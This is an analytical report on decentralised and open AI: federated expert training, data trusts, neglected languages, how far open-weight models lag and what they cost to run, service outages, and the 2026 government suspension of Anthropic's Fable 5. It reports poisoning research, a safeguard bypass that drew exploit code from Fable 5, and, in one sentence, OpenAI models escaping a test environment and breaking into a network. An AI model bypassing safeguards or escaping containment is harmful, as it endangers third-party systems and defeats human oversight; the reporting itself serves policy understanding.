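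Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, adapted the idea to the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and use tools. Their model scored 49.1 on average, against 50.5 for one retrained on everything, though it was nearly 10 points worse at programming. To achieve this, they had to give up some of the separation between owners, because the last step needs 5 per cent of the instruction data from every subject in one place. Their method also averages changes to the parts that all the experts share, so deleting an expert would leave traces of its data unless the operator recalculated that average.

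An expert can also leak text from its training data. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted how often at least one of ten attempts nearly reproduced the text that followed. The rate was 0.7 per cent for FlexOlmo, 1.6 per cent for a model trained on the mathematics data alone and 0.1 per cent for a model that had never seen it. The 1.6 per cent is probably the better guide, because anyone who receives an owner's expert can examine it on its own. That rate may be acceptable for textbooks but not for medical records, and Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for sensitive data. *MetaMoE* (2026) adds that the router entry reveals an average of the owner's private documents in numerical form, although FlexOlmo adjusts that entry during training.

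The right to withdraw gives owners bargaining power, for example when a licence expires, but only over an operator who has to honour it. Once the combined weights are public, anyone with a copy can keep using the expert after its owner withdraws it. Withdrawal also creates a new risk for users, because an owner in a dispute could remove a capability they depend on.

### Data that nobody else can inspect

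Privacy makes mistakes and sabotage harder to find. Covenant-72B's validator could check whether a participant had trained on the text it had been given, but a federated server has no such text to check. The server also usually has to trust each participant to report how many examples it has, which determines how much that participant influences the average. Even honest owners can cause errors if they use the same label for different things.

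In data poisoning, someone plants examples that teach a model a hidden behaviour. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of planted documents needed to do this did not grow much as models and their training sets became larger. A small contributor can therefore do more harm than its share of the data suggests. The researchers tested a harmless behaviour in models much smaller than the leading ones, and they trained on pooled text, so the result may not apply directly to federated averaging.

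Central collection has the same weakness, because anyone can publish a web page that a company may later scrape. But the holder of a central collection can search it after finding a problem. FlexOlmo partly substitutes for that search by letting an operator test each expert separately and remove a suspect one without seeing its data.

### Cooperatives and trusts

A hospital can join a federated project without asking its patients, so keeping data in place does not give the people it describes a say in its use. Cooperatives and trusts address this by changing who makes the decision. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) describes organisations whose members collectively control their data and share the benefits. MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative, lets its members decide which studies may use their records. In a data trust, an independent trustee manages the pooled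 data for the members' benefit, according to the OECD's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2025). A trust takes less of its members' time than a cooperative, but it gives them less direct control and depends heavily on the trustee.

The GovLab's *The Data Commons Landscape*, a survey of shared data collections, found only 13 created specifically to advance AI. A newer attempt, the Mozilla Data Collective, began in November 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026) describes it as a marketplace based on consent and community ownership.

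Joint control brings bargaining power only if a developer can't get similar data elsewhere. Developers can easily replace one person's messages, but not the health records of a whole region. Some website owners can at least refuse access. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data, examined C4, the web collection that Sani and colleagues used. Within a year, new restrictions had closed off about 5 per cent of its text to AI crawlers, and over 28 per cent of the text from its most important actively maintained sources. Large companies can pay for licences, but universities and small developers often can't afford them, so stronger rights for data owners may leave fewer organisations able to build models.

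### Languages that training data neglects

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), by the Data Provenance Initiative, audited nearly 4,000 public training datasets in 608 languages, from organisations in 67 countries. It found that the number of languages and countries represented had risen, but the balance between them had not improved significantly since 2013. *MIT Technology Review* reported that over 90 per cent of the datasets came from Europe and North America and under 4 per cent from Africa.

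Models reflect this imbalance. For *Global PIQA* (2025), 335 researchers in 65 countries wrote questions about everyday physical situations in 116 language varieties. The best models did well overall, but their accuracy was up to 37 per cent lower in some languages with little training data, on a test where guessing would score 50 per cent. Measuring this gap required people who speak these languages, though newer models may have narrowed it since.

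Masakhane is a network of researchers and volunteers who work on African languages. In 2020 it published translation benchmarks for more than 30 of them, and many of the contributors had no formal training in the field. Its members later labelled the names of people, places and organisations in news articles in ten languages, so that developers could train and test software that recognises such names. Most of this work reaches the public only after researchers and companies turn it into products.

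Common Voice, which Mozilla started in 2017, collects recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. Other volunteers listen and vote on whether each recording matches the text, and anyone may use the results for any purpose. By 2024 it had over 30,000 hours of speech in more than 120 languages. In an early test, Mozilla's researchers used the recordings to adapt an English speech recogniser to 12 languages, including Welsh, Breton and Kabyle. For most of them, the test produced the first published results for a modern system of this kind. The voting also checks the quality of the recordings, which a server cannot do with private data, though it works poorly for languages with few volunteers.

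Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, chose to keep control of the recordings it collects. In 2018 it ran a ten-day campaign in which about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech. By 2024 its speech recogniser was transcribing Māori with 92 per cent accuracy, according to NVIDIA, whose software it used. Te Hiku Media regards itself as the guardian rather than the owner of the recordings, and its licence permits only uses that benefit Māori people.

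That licence could not stop other companies from training models on Māori speech. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser whose training data included over 1,000 hours of audio labelled as Māori. Te Hiku Media objected that nobody had explained where the audio came from or whether the speakers had agreed. A community can refuse to share its own recordings, but its bargaining power is limited if a company can find other recordings online.

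A large company can also widen access faster than a community can alone. In November 2025, Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a set of speech recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, about 500 of which no such system had covered before. For 78 per cent of the languages, the largest model got fewer than 10 characters in 100 wrong. The system depended on contributions from many communities, and local organisations recruited and paid native speakers to record some of the training data, but Meta trained the models and decided to publish the weights.

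Communities that keep their recordings depend less on such decisions, because they can use the recordings to adapt another model if a company drops a small language or changes its terms. Te Hiku Media built a useful recogniser from a few hundred hours of speech. A community with only a subscription would have to start collecting recordings again.

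## Measurements of who can run open-weight models

People who want to adapt a model, or keep one that nobody can take away, usually start with open weights. The benefit depends on how good the available models are and what it takes to run them. The strongest open-weight model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI had published on 4 November. It was about three months behind the best closed models on general tests, but it is so large that most people can use it only on someone else's machines.

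### How far behind the best open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December, the open-weight model K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

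A lag of this kind grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights, the shortest of the five release-day lags that Raschka gives. An average over time is steadier, and Epoch AI found an average lag of four months when it compared the best open and closed models on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. This method is lenient towards open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average rose to six months.

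Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) put the lag at six to seven months in October. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April.

The method of counting explains little of the difference from Raschka's three months. His rule would start the clock at GPT-5.5's release on 23 April, which still gives almost six months. The choice of model and skill matters more. K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet available in October. Closed models had also improved unusually fast at hacking in April, as the UK AI Security Institute notes in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

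K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the lag in cyber capability, though less than its general scores suggest. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training to limit misuse. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the removal cut the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* reports that it beat GLM-5.3 on two other hacking tests, by 74.7 to 54.4 and by 20.7 to 15.0, but trailed all three closed models in the comparison.

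The gap between open and closed models may also be wider on longer tasks. AISI tested GLM-5.3's predecessor on 70 short cyber tasks and found it level with closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, the same model only matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had few such simulations.

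*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the test questions are public and by eight to ten months when they are private. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may work harder to raise their scores on public tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a similar allowance in *On Kimi K3*, where his median guess was that K3.1 Pro's predecessor lagged by six months.

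| Who measured | What they compared | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on a long one |
| Barry | Cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public and private tests | 4 to 6 months and 8 to 10 months |

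It is unclear whether open models are catching up with closed ones. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, calculated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla put the gap at 4.4 months, so at those rates it would close in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's figures suggest the gap is growing, with an average lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026.

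The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays constant. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that when the model became available through Moonshot's own service in October, it scored 55 on a separate Artificial Analysis index, 3 points below the leader. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes the tests in that index from time to time, which could explain some of the change.

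### The memory a large model needs

A machine has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. The space they take up, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits used for each, divided by eight. For K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights, that is

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes, at 4 bits

2.8 × 10¹² × 8 / 8 = 2.8 × 10¹² bytes, or 2.8 terabytes, at 8 bits

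Storing each weight in fewer bits, known as quantisation, saves memory but can make a model less accurate. Moonshot reduced this loss of accuracy in Kimi K3, which is the same size, by training it to work with 4-bit weights. The published file is 1.56 terabytes, slightly larger than the formula implies. Its format adds an 8-bit scale to every block of 32 weights, which brings the total to 1.49 terabytes. Developers also usually keep some sensitive parts of a model at higher precision, which may account for the rest.

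The table compares four typical machines. It reserves a fifth of their memory for the text they are processing and for other software.

| Machine | Largest model at 4 bits | Largest model at 8 bits | Machines needed for K3.1 Pro at 4 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with 32 GB | 51 billion weights | 26 billion | 55 | 110 |
| Workstation with a 96 GB graphics card | 154 billion | 77 billion | 19 | 37 |
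| Server in a university cluster, with eight 80 GB H100 chips | 1 trillion | 512 billion | 3 | 6 |
| Rented server with eight 288 GB B300 chips | 3.7 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 1 | 2 |

The laptops and workstations are included only to show scale, because dozens of them on an ordinary network would be very slow. A university could link three of its servers, but that would take 24 chips away from other researchers, and three servers is the minimum. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 lists at least 64 chips, enough to serve many users. Mozilla describes the model as open, but says most people who have it cannot run it.

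K3.1 Pro needs much less computation than its size suggests because it uses only a few of its experts, or specialised parts, for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights per token, but the next token may need different ones, so all 2.8 trillion must be quickly accessible.

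A laptop owner could keep the weights on a large internal drive and read the experts as needed. At 4 bits per weight, this would require reading up to 52 gigabytes per token. A fast drive reads about 7 gigabytes per second, so each token would take about seven seconds and a 500-token answer about an hour. Models that reason at length before answering would take far longer.

Cheaper equipment may help organisations more than individuals. In November, the hardware companies Skymizer and MiTAC announced a single air-cooled server with 2 terabytes of memory for Kimi K3, according to the press release *Skymizer and MiTAC run 2.8 trillion parameter AI model on server* (VIR, 2026). The companies had not yet confirmed which workloads it could handle.

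### What smaller models can do

People who want to run a model at home have to choose a much smaller one. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, and the best that fits on one graphics processor (GPU) scored 40. Those scores are 10 and 23 points below the top, so the four-month lag applies only to people who can use the largest open models. The drop could be greater for home users, since a B300 GPU has nine times the memory of a high-end 32-gigabyte gaming card. Even Inkling-Small, which Thinking Machines designed to be compact, needs at least 180 gigabytes.

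Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards trailed the frontier by a year or less. More recent figures would be useful, because the frontier now moves further in a year.

Many requests don't need a frontier model. In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues tested more than 20 small models on about a million real questions and estimated that the share local models could handle rose from 23 per cent in 2023 to 71 per cent in 2025. These were single questions about everyday topics or reasoning problems, not jobs in which a model works for hours with other software. Longer jobs are harder, and one mistake can spoil the rest of the work. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work in 2026, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined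 ones.

A small local model is therefore a good fallback for drafting, translation or questions about private documents, and it works without an internet connection. A clinic that relies on a frontier model for difficult cases would still lose that help in an outage.

### Why competing hosts widen access

Most users don't need to own the hardware, because any company with enough chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. Sharing a server greatly reduces the cost per person, because a chip that reads a weight from memory can use that weight for many people's requests at once.

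Suppose a server costs $40 an hour. If it produces 50 tokens per second for one user, a million tokens cost $222. If hundreds of people share it and it produces 5,000 tokens per second in total, the cost falls to $2.22. Sharing therefore lets someone with a phone and a few dollars use a model that needs a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The developer of a closed model can do the same, but it also decides who may sell access and on what terms. With open weights, a customer who dislikes one host's price, privacy policy or reliability can move to another and keep the same model, along with any adaptations and tested instructions. A host can also run a Chinese model without sending data to China. AISI accessed the two Chinese models it tested through companies other than their developers.

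Open models can be very cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long hacking simulation cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was also less capable. The largest open models have a smaller price advantage. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output on Moonshot's service, which Willison notes is the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A model with a low price per token may also save less than it appears to if it uses more tokens for the same job, as Mowshowitz found likely for Kimi K3.

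Hosts running the same weights can differ in quality because they round the weights differently or have bugs in their software. In 2025 Moonshot published a test of companies that hosted an earlier Kimi model, after finding that some were much less reliable than others when the model used software tools. Customers who plan to switch hosts in an emergency should therefore test the backup host beforehand.

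The licence can also limit competition. Metro Libre reports that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign an agreement with Moonshot before selling K3.1 Pro as a service. Small hosts can enter freely, but the large ones that could replace Moonshot's own service need its consent. Inkling-Small has no such condition because Thinking Machines released it under the Apache 2.0 licence.

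There are few reliable figures for each host's share of a particular model's use. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models, lists the companies that offer each one, but those companies may not be independent of each other, since several may rent chips from the same cloud.

### Which open models people use

Downloads show which models developers start with, but they are a poor measure of use, because automated systems may download the same file thousands of times and a host can serve millions of people from one download. The software newsletter Technically reports that Alibaba's Qwen family had passed a billion downloads by March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Qwen had 153.6 million downloads in February alone, more than the next eight competitors combined.

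Derivative models, which developers build from existing ones, give a better idea of dependence. From late 2023 to March 2026, about 70 per cent of new derivatives were based on Qwen, according to figures that Technically cites. The share based on Meta's Llama fell from about 40 to about 10 per cent over the same period. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, likewise describes adoption as extremely concentrated, even though far more developers release open models than closed ones.

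OpenRouter's records measure actual use. Tom's Hardware reports that eight of its ten busiest models in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of them. But OpenRouter's users are often software developers looking for a good price. Most users of ChatGPT or Claude use the company's own app and don't appear in these figures.

In Mozilla's *Inaugural 'State of Open Source AI' Report* (2026), open models account for roughly a third of AI use but only 4 per cent of revenue. If both shares describe the same market, closed models earn about 12 times as much for each unit of use:

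(96 / 67) / (4 / 33) ≈ 12

Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. But the report's revenue figure is a sign that people still pay for closed models when the work matters most to them. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) adds that businesses often prefer closed models because open ones are harder to deploy, support and govern. A firm without specialist staff may be legally allowed to run a model but unable to do so.

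### Inference on volunteers' computers

Volunteers have also tried to run large models together. In 2022, Borzunov and colleagues released Petals, which split the layers of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, among home and laboratory computers, much as Pluralis later did for training. Petals produced about one token per second with consumer graphics cards. That was slow, but much faster than running the model on one such card and repeatedly loading the weights that did not fit in its memory.

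Inference over the internet needs far less bandwidth than training, because each machine sends the next only a few thousand numbers per token. The main problem is delay, since the model must finish each token before it can start the next. If a request passes through 10 machines and each adds 50 milliseconds, each token takes half a second and a 500-token answer takes over four minutes.

K3.1 Pro would be much slower. At 4 bits per parameter, one copy would need 73 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, with a fifth of their memory reserved. With the same delay, each token would take 3.7 seconds and the answer would take half an hour. Pluralis's training run allowed about 60 contributors' machines at a time, so that network would have been too small.

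Splitting a model also makes it less reliable. If it is split across 10 machines that are each available 99 per cent of the time, the whole model is available only 90 per cent of the time. With two independent machines for every part, this rises to 99.9 per cent. Petals saved the data users had sent to each machine, so that if one failed, a replacement could continue from the same point.

Privacy is harder to fix because the volunteer who runs the model's first layers can work out what the user wrote. Encrypting the data in transit doesn't prevent this, since the volunteer's computer has to decrypt it to process it. Petals' developers advised people with sensitive data to set up a private group of computers they trust. Some newer chips can hide data from their owner while processing it, but the user then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

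Later networks mostly avoid splitting each request across machines. AI Horde sends it to one volunteer who can run the whole model, which removes delays between machines but favours small models. Chutes, a commercial service on the Bittensor blockchain, pays independent operators for the use of more powerful chips. Such services can be fast enough for ordinary use, but they resemble a marketplace of small hosts more than home computers working together.

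### What a downloaded copy protects against

One objection to open weights is that they merely replace users' dependence on OpenAI or Anthropic with dependence on a few Chinese developers, Nvidia's chips, a cloud company and Hugging Face. The adoption figures support the point about Chinese developers. Ergo offers an American alternative, but it lags about three months further behind.

Open developers may also depend on the closed companies they compete with. In September 2026, American security agencies alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on data extracted from Claude Fable 5. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla's report calls this claim "asserted, and unshown". If the claim is true, Anthropic could slow Moonshot's progress by blocking such extraction.

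Dependence on Nvidia is weakening in China. Huawei adapted its Ascend chips to run K3.1 Pro on the day Moonshot released the weights, according to IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署* (2026). Two days later, the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads announced that its chips could also run the model, according to IT之家's *Day-0 支持*, though they had to convert the 4-bit weights to an 8-bit format during use. Neither announcement shows that these chips match Nvidia's in speed or cost, but having these alternatives reduces the risk that one manufacturer could make the model unusable.

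The objection does not account for the difference between a service and a file. A company can change or withdraw a closed model overnight. Moonshot can stop releasing new models, and China's draft export rules might affect future releases, but neither can delete the copies that people already hold. If Hugging Face removed the file, those copies would remain, and their owners could share them elsewhere if the licence allowed it. AISI similarly describes an open model as a dependable base that its provider cannot change or discontinue. For the same reason, developers cannot recall a dangerous open model or add new safeguards to every copy.

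This protection works only for people who prepare in advance. Downloading 1.4 terabytes takes about six hours at 500 megabits per second and two and a half days at 50. Users also need the software that runs the model and access to suitable chips. A hospital that has saved the weights but rents all its computing from one cloud would still lose service if that cloud cut it off. If another host was available, the hospital could resume work without retraining the model or rewriting its instructions.

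A saved copy also becomes outdated. Its knowledge stops at the end of training, although a search tool can supply newer facts and owners can train it further. The software around it needs security updates, and future chips may not support its format. Most importantly, it falls behind newer models. At Mozilla's estimated rate, the length of tasks that closed models can handle grows 4.5-fold in a year. METR estimated a faster rate in November 2026, a doubling every 3.6 months, which is a 10-fold increase in a year. An old copy will still translate a letter as well as before, but it may be of little use for finding security flaws when attackers have newer models.

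## Cases in which access to AI was cut off

Since 2025, people have lost AI services because of technical faults, a US government order and restrictions on who may test or receive new models. Each case gives some rough evidence of which arrangements help, because some users lost a service while others, with a different provider or their own copy of a model, carried on.

### Technical outages

On 10 June 2025, a routine operating system update on OpenAI's servers disconnected many of their chips from the network. ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface produced frequent errors for more than ten hours. The fault did not affect Anthropic or Google, so anyone who could switch to their models could keep working. Having a second provider helped much less on 18 November 2025, when the network company Cloudflare had an outage. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on it to carry traffic to their websites,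 so many users could reach neither ChatGPT nor Claude.

The table separates faults at AI companies from faults in infrastructure that several companies share. The durations come from the companies' incident reports and status pages. They cover the whole incident, though many customers recovered sooner.

| Date | What failed | Duration | AI services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI company's own fault** | | | |
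| 10 June 2025 | OpenAI's servers | More than 10 hours | ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface |
| 2 March 2026 | Logging in to Claude | Several hours | Claude's website and apps, but not its programming interface |
| **Shared infrastructure** | | | |
| 12 June 2025 | Google Cloud | Over 7 hours | Google's AI platform for businesses, Cloudflare's AI service |
| 20 October 2025 | Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Virginia | About 15 hours | The AI search engine Perplexity |
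| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare | Nearly 6 hours, the worst of it about 3 | ChatGPT and Claude |
| 5 December 2025 | Cloudflare | 25 minutes | Claude |

In the redundancy model, two independent providers that are each down 1 per cent of the time are down together for 53 minutes a year. Cloudflare's November failure alone cut off access to both ChatGPT and Claude for more than three times as long. It began when a database change doubled the size of a file used to detect bots, and the software that read it crashed on machines around the world. Gemini runs on Google's own network and stayed up, so it was a better backup for ChatGPT users that day than Claude was.

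Customers can't always see a shared dependency in advance. Cloudflare has its own network, but in June 2025 one of its storage systems partly relied on Google Cloud. When Google Cloud failed, Cloudflare's service for running AI models rejected every request for almost two and a half hours. A customer who had chosen Cloudflare as an alternative to Google could have lost access to both.

Physical separation can fail too. Amazon divides each cloud region into several zones so that a fault in one leaves the others running. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged two of the three zones in its United Arab Emirates region, and banks and payment companies there lost service. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world, but only customers allowed to move their data out of the country could do so.

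There is less evidence on whether an outage at one AI company overloads its rivals. Claude and Perplexity both went down shortly after ChatGPT on 4 June 2024, and some observers suspected that ChatGPT's users had overwhelmed them, but neither company confirmed it.

An open-weight model running on a user's own computer would have kept working through every outage in the table, but the same model rented from a host in Amazon's Virginia data centres might have failed along with the other services there.

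### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The longest interruption was caused by a government order, not a technical failure. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Three days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether abroad or in the United States. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

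According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

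The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Fable 5 was unavailable for at least 18 days, or about 430 hours. A provider that is down 1 per cent of the time would take almost five years to accumulate that much downtime.

Mythos 5 remained restricted, although the government allowed Anthropic to restore it for a set of American organisations on 26 June. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* reports that the terms covered listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners when Fable 5 returned.

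Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been out for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model. The European Union had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. More than 100 security experts signed an open letter against the restrictions. Steptoe's *The AI in your practice can vanish by government order* quotes their complaint that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it.

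### What users switched to

The best available evidence comes from OpenRouter's records. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated each developer's share of the text that users sent through it:

| Developer (per cent of tokens) | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| Z.ai, which makes GLM | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9 | 24.5 | 25.3 | 22.1 |
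| Google | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell by 3.1 percentage points, mostly to GLM's benefit. But it measures from the week Anthropic launched Fable 5, when curiosity had probably raised its share. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic lost only 1.5 points. Its traffic still grew over the month, from about 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 5.6 trillion, because OpenRouter as a whole was growing. Many Fable 5 users may have gone back to Anthropic's older models.

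GLM's rise has another explanation. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June and published its weights the next day, and a cheap new model would have attracted users whenever it came out. DeepSeek lost much more of its share than Anthropic did, though no government had restricted DeepSeek. The starting figure of zero is also doubtful, because the same analysis records about 63 billion tokens a day for the older GLM-5.1 in early June, which would be nearly 2 per cent of the total.

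Some developers found GLM-5.2 an adequate replacement. One group built two working programs with it over a weekend for $20, but others complained that its reasoning kept returning to the same points. The analyst Poe Zhao described the change as "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers used GLM alongside their existing models.

OpenAI may also have gained from the uncertainty. In July, the developer Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was winning users because people did not know how long Fable 5 would stay in Anthropic's subscription plans. This uncertainty was more about Anthropic's pricing than the government's order, but customers who have lost a service once may be quicker to leave when its terms are unclear.

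### The security case for the order

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios reports that Amazon and at least five other companies contacted senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access.

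David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, officials were convinced Amazon's findings proved a threat to national security and called the order a last resort. Nolan adds that the government reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the same technique, although the evidence is unclear and Anthropic said officials never raised the matter.

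If the danger had been as serious as officials feared, central control would have been very valuable. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide within about five hours of receiving the order and about a day after Amazon's first call. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Every user got the new safeguard when the model returned, which would have been impossible with an open-weight model.

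Evidence made public later suggests the danger was much smaller. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom it shared Amazon's report, also told Axios that the response seemed out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day.

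The suspension therefore cut off access to Fable 5 while the ability that had alarmed the government was still available in other models. Officials did not have Anthropic's results on 12 June, but trying the same prompts on a few other models might have given them a good idea of whether those models had the same ability. The suspension lasted more than two weeks, which is harder to defend than a short precautionary pause.

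Anthropic could repair every copy of the model at once, but the repair also made every copy less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that users also complained about refusals to answer basic biology questions.

### Criticism of the precedent

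The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* (2026) accepts that the government may need to act against a dangerous model, but objects to how it acted. Export controls usually target particular uses, such as developing a weapon. This order cut a class of people off from a whole service, under criteria the government had not published. Ten days earlier, President Trump had told agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. The settlement was also private, so other developers cannot tell from it what the government will require of them.

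The Atlantic Council proposes three reforms:

1. The Commerce Department would publish the criteria for restricting a model, including which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Congress would then put these criteria into law.
2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI models, would assess the danger. The export-control agency could restrict a model only if the centre had made a written finding.
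3. An emergency order would require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". Congressional committees would receive it within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

The second reform would decentralise governance, because neither agency could suspend a model alone. Requiring agreement makes a mistaken suspension less likely but a mistaken failure to act more likely, as with the five laboratories deciding whether to publish a model. The third reform would not have shortened this suspension, which ended well within 30 days. Requiring evidence of ongoing harm could also prevent a government from withdrawing a model before anyone has misused it, when withdrawal does the most good. Requiring likely serious harm instead, with a much shorter initial limit, would fit the security argument better.

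Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. Some members of Congress take a similar view. In an August letter (US Senate, 2026), they criticise the lack of transparency in the Fable 5 case but also argue that the government cannot be passive. They cite a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network.

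### Protection against a government order

A second American provider was enough protection in June because the order named only Anthropic. That protection looked weaker within two weeks, when the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a model's launch. GPT-5.6 became widely available in July, but for a short time access to both companies' newest models depended on the US government's decisions. For a foreign customer, every American provider depends on the US government, just as ChatGPT and Claude both depended on Cloudflare.

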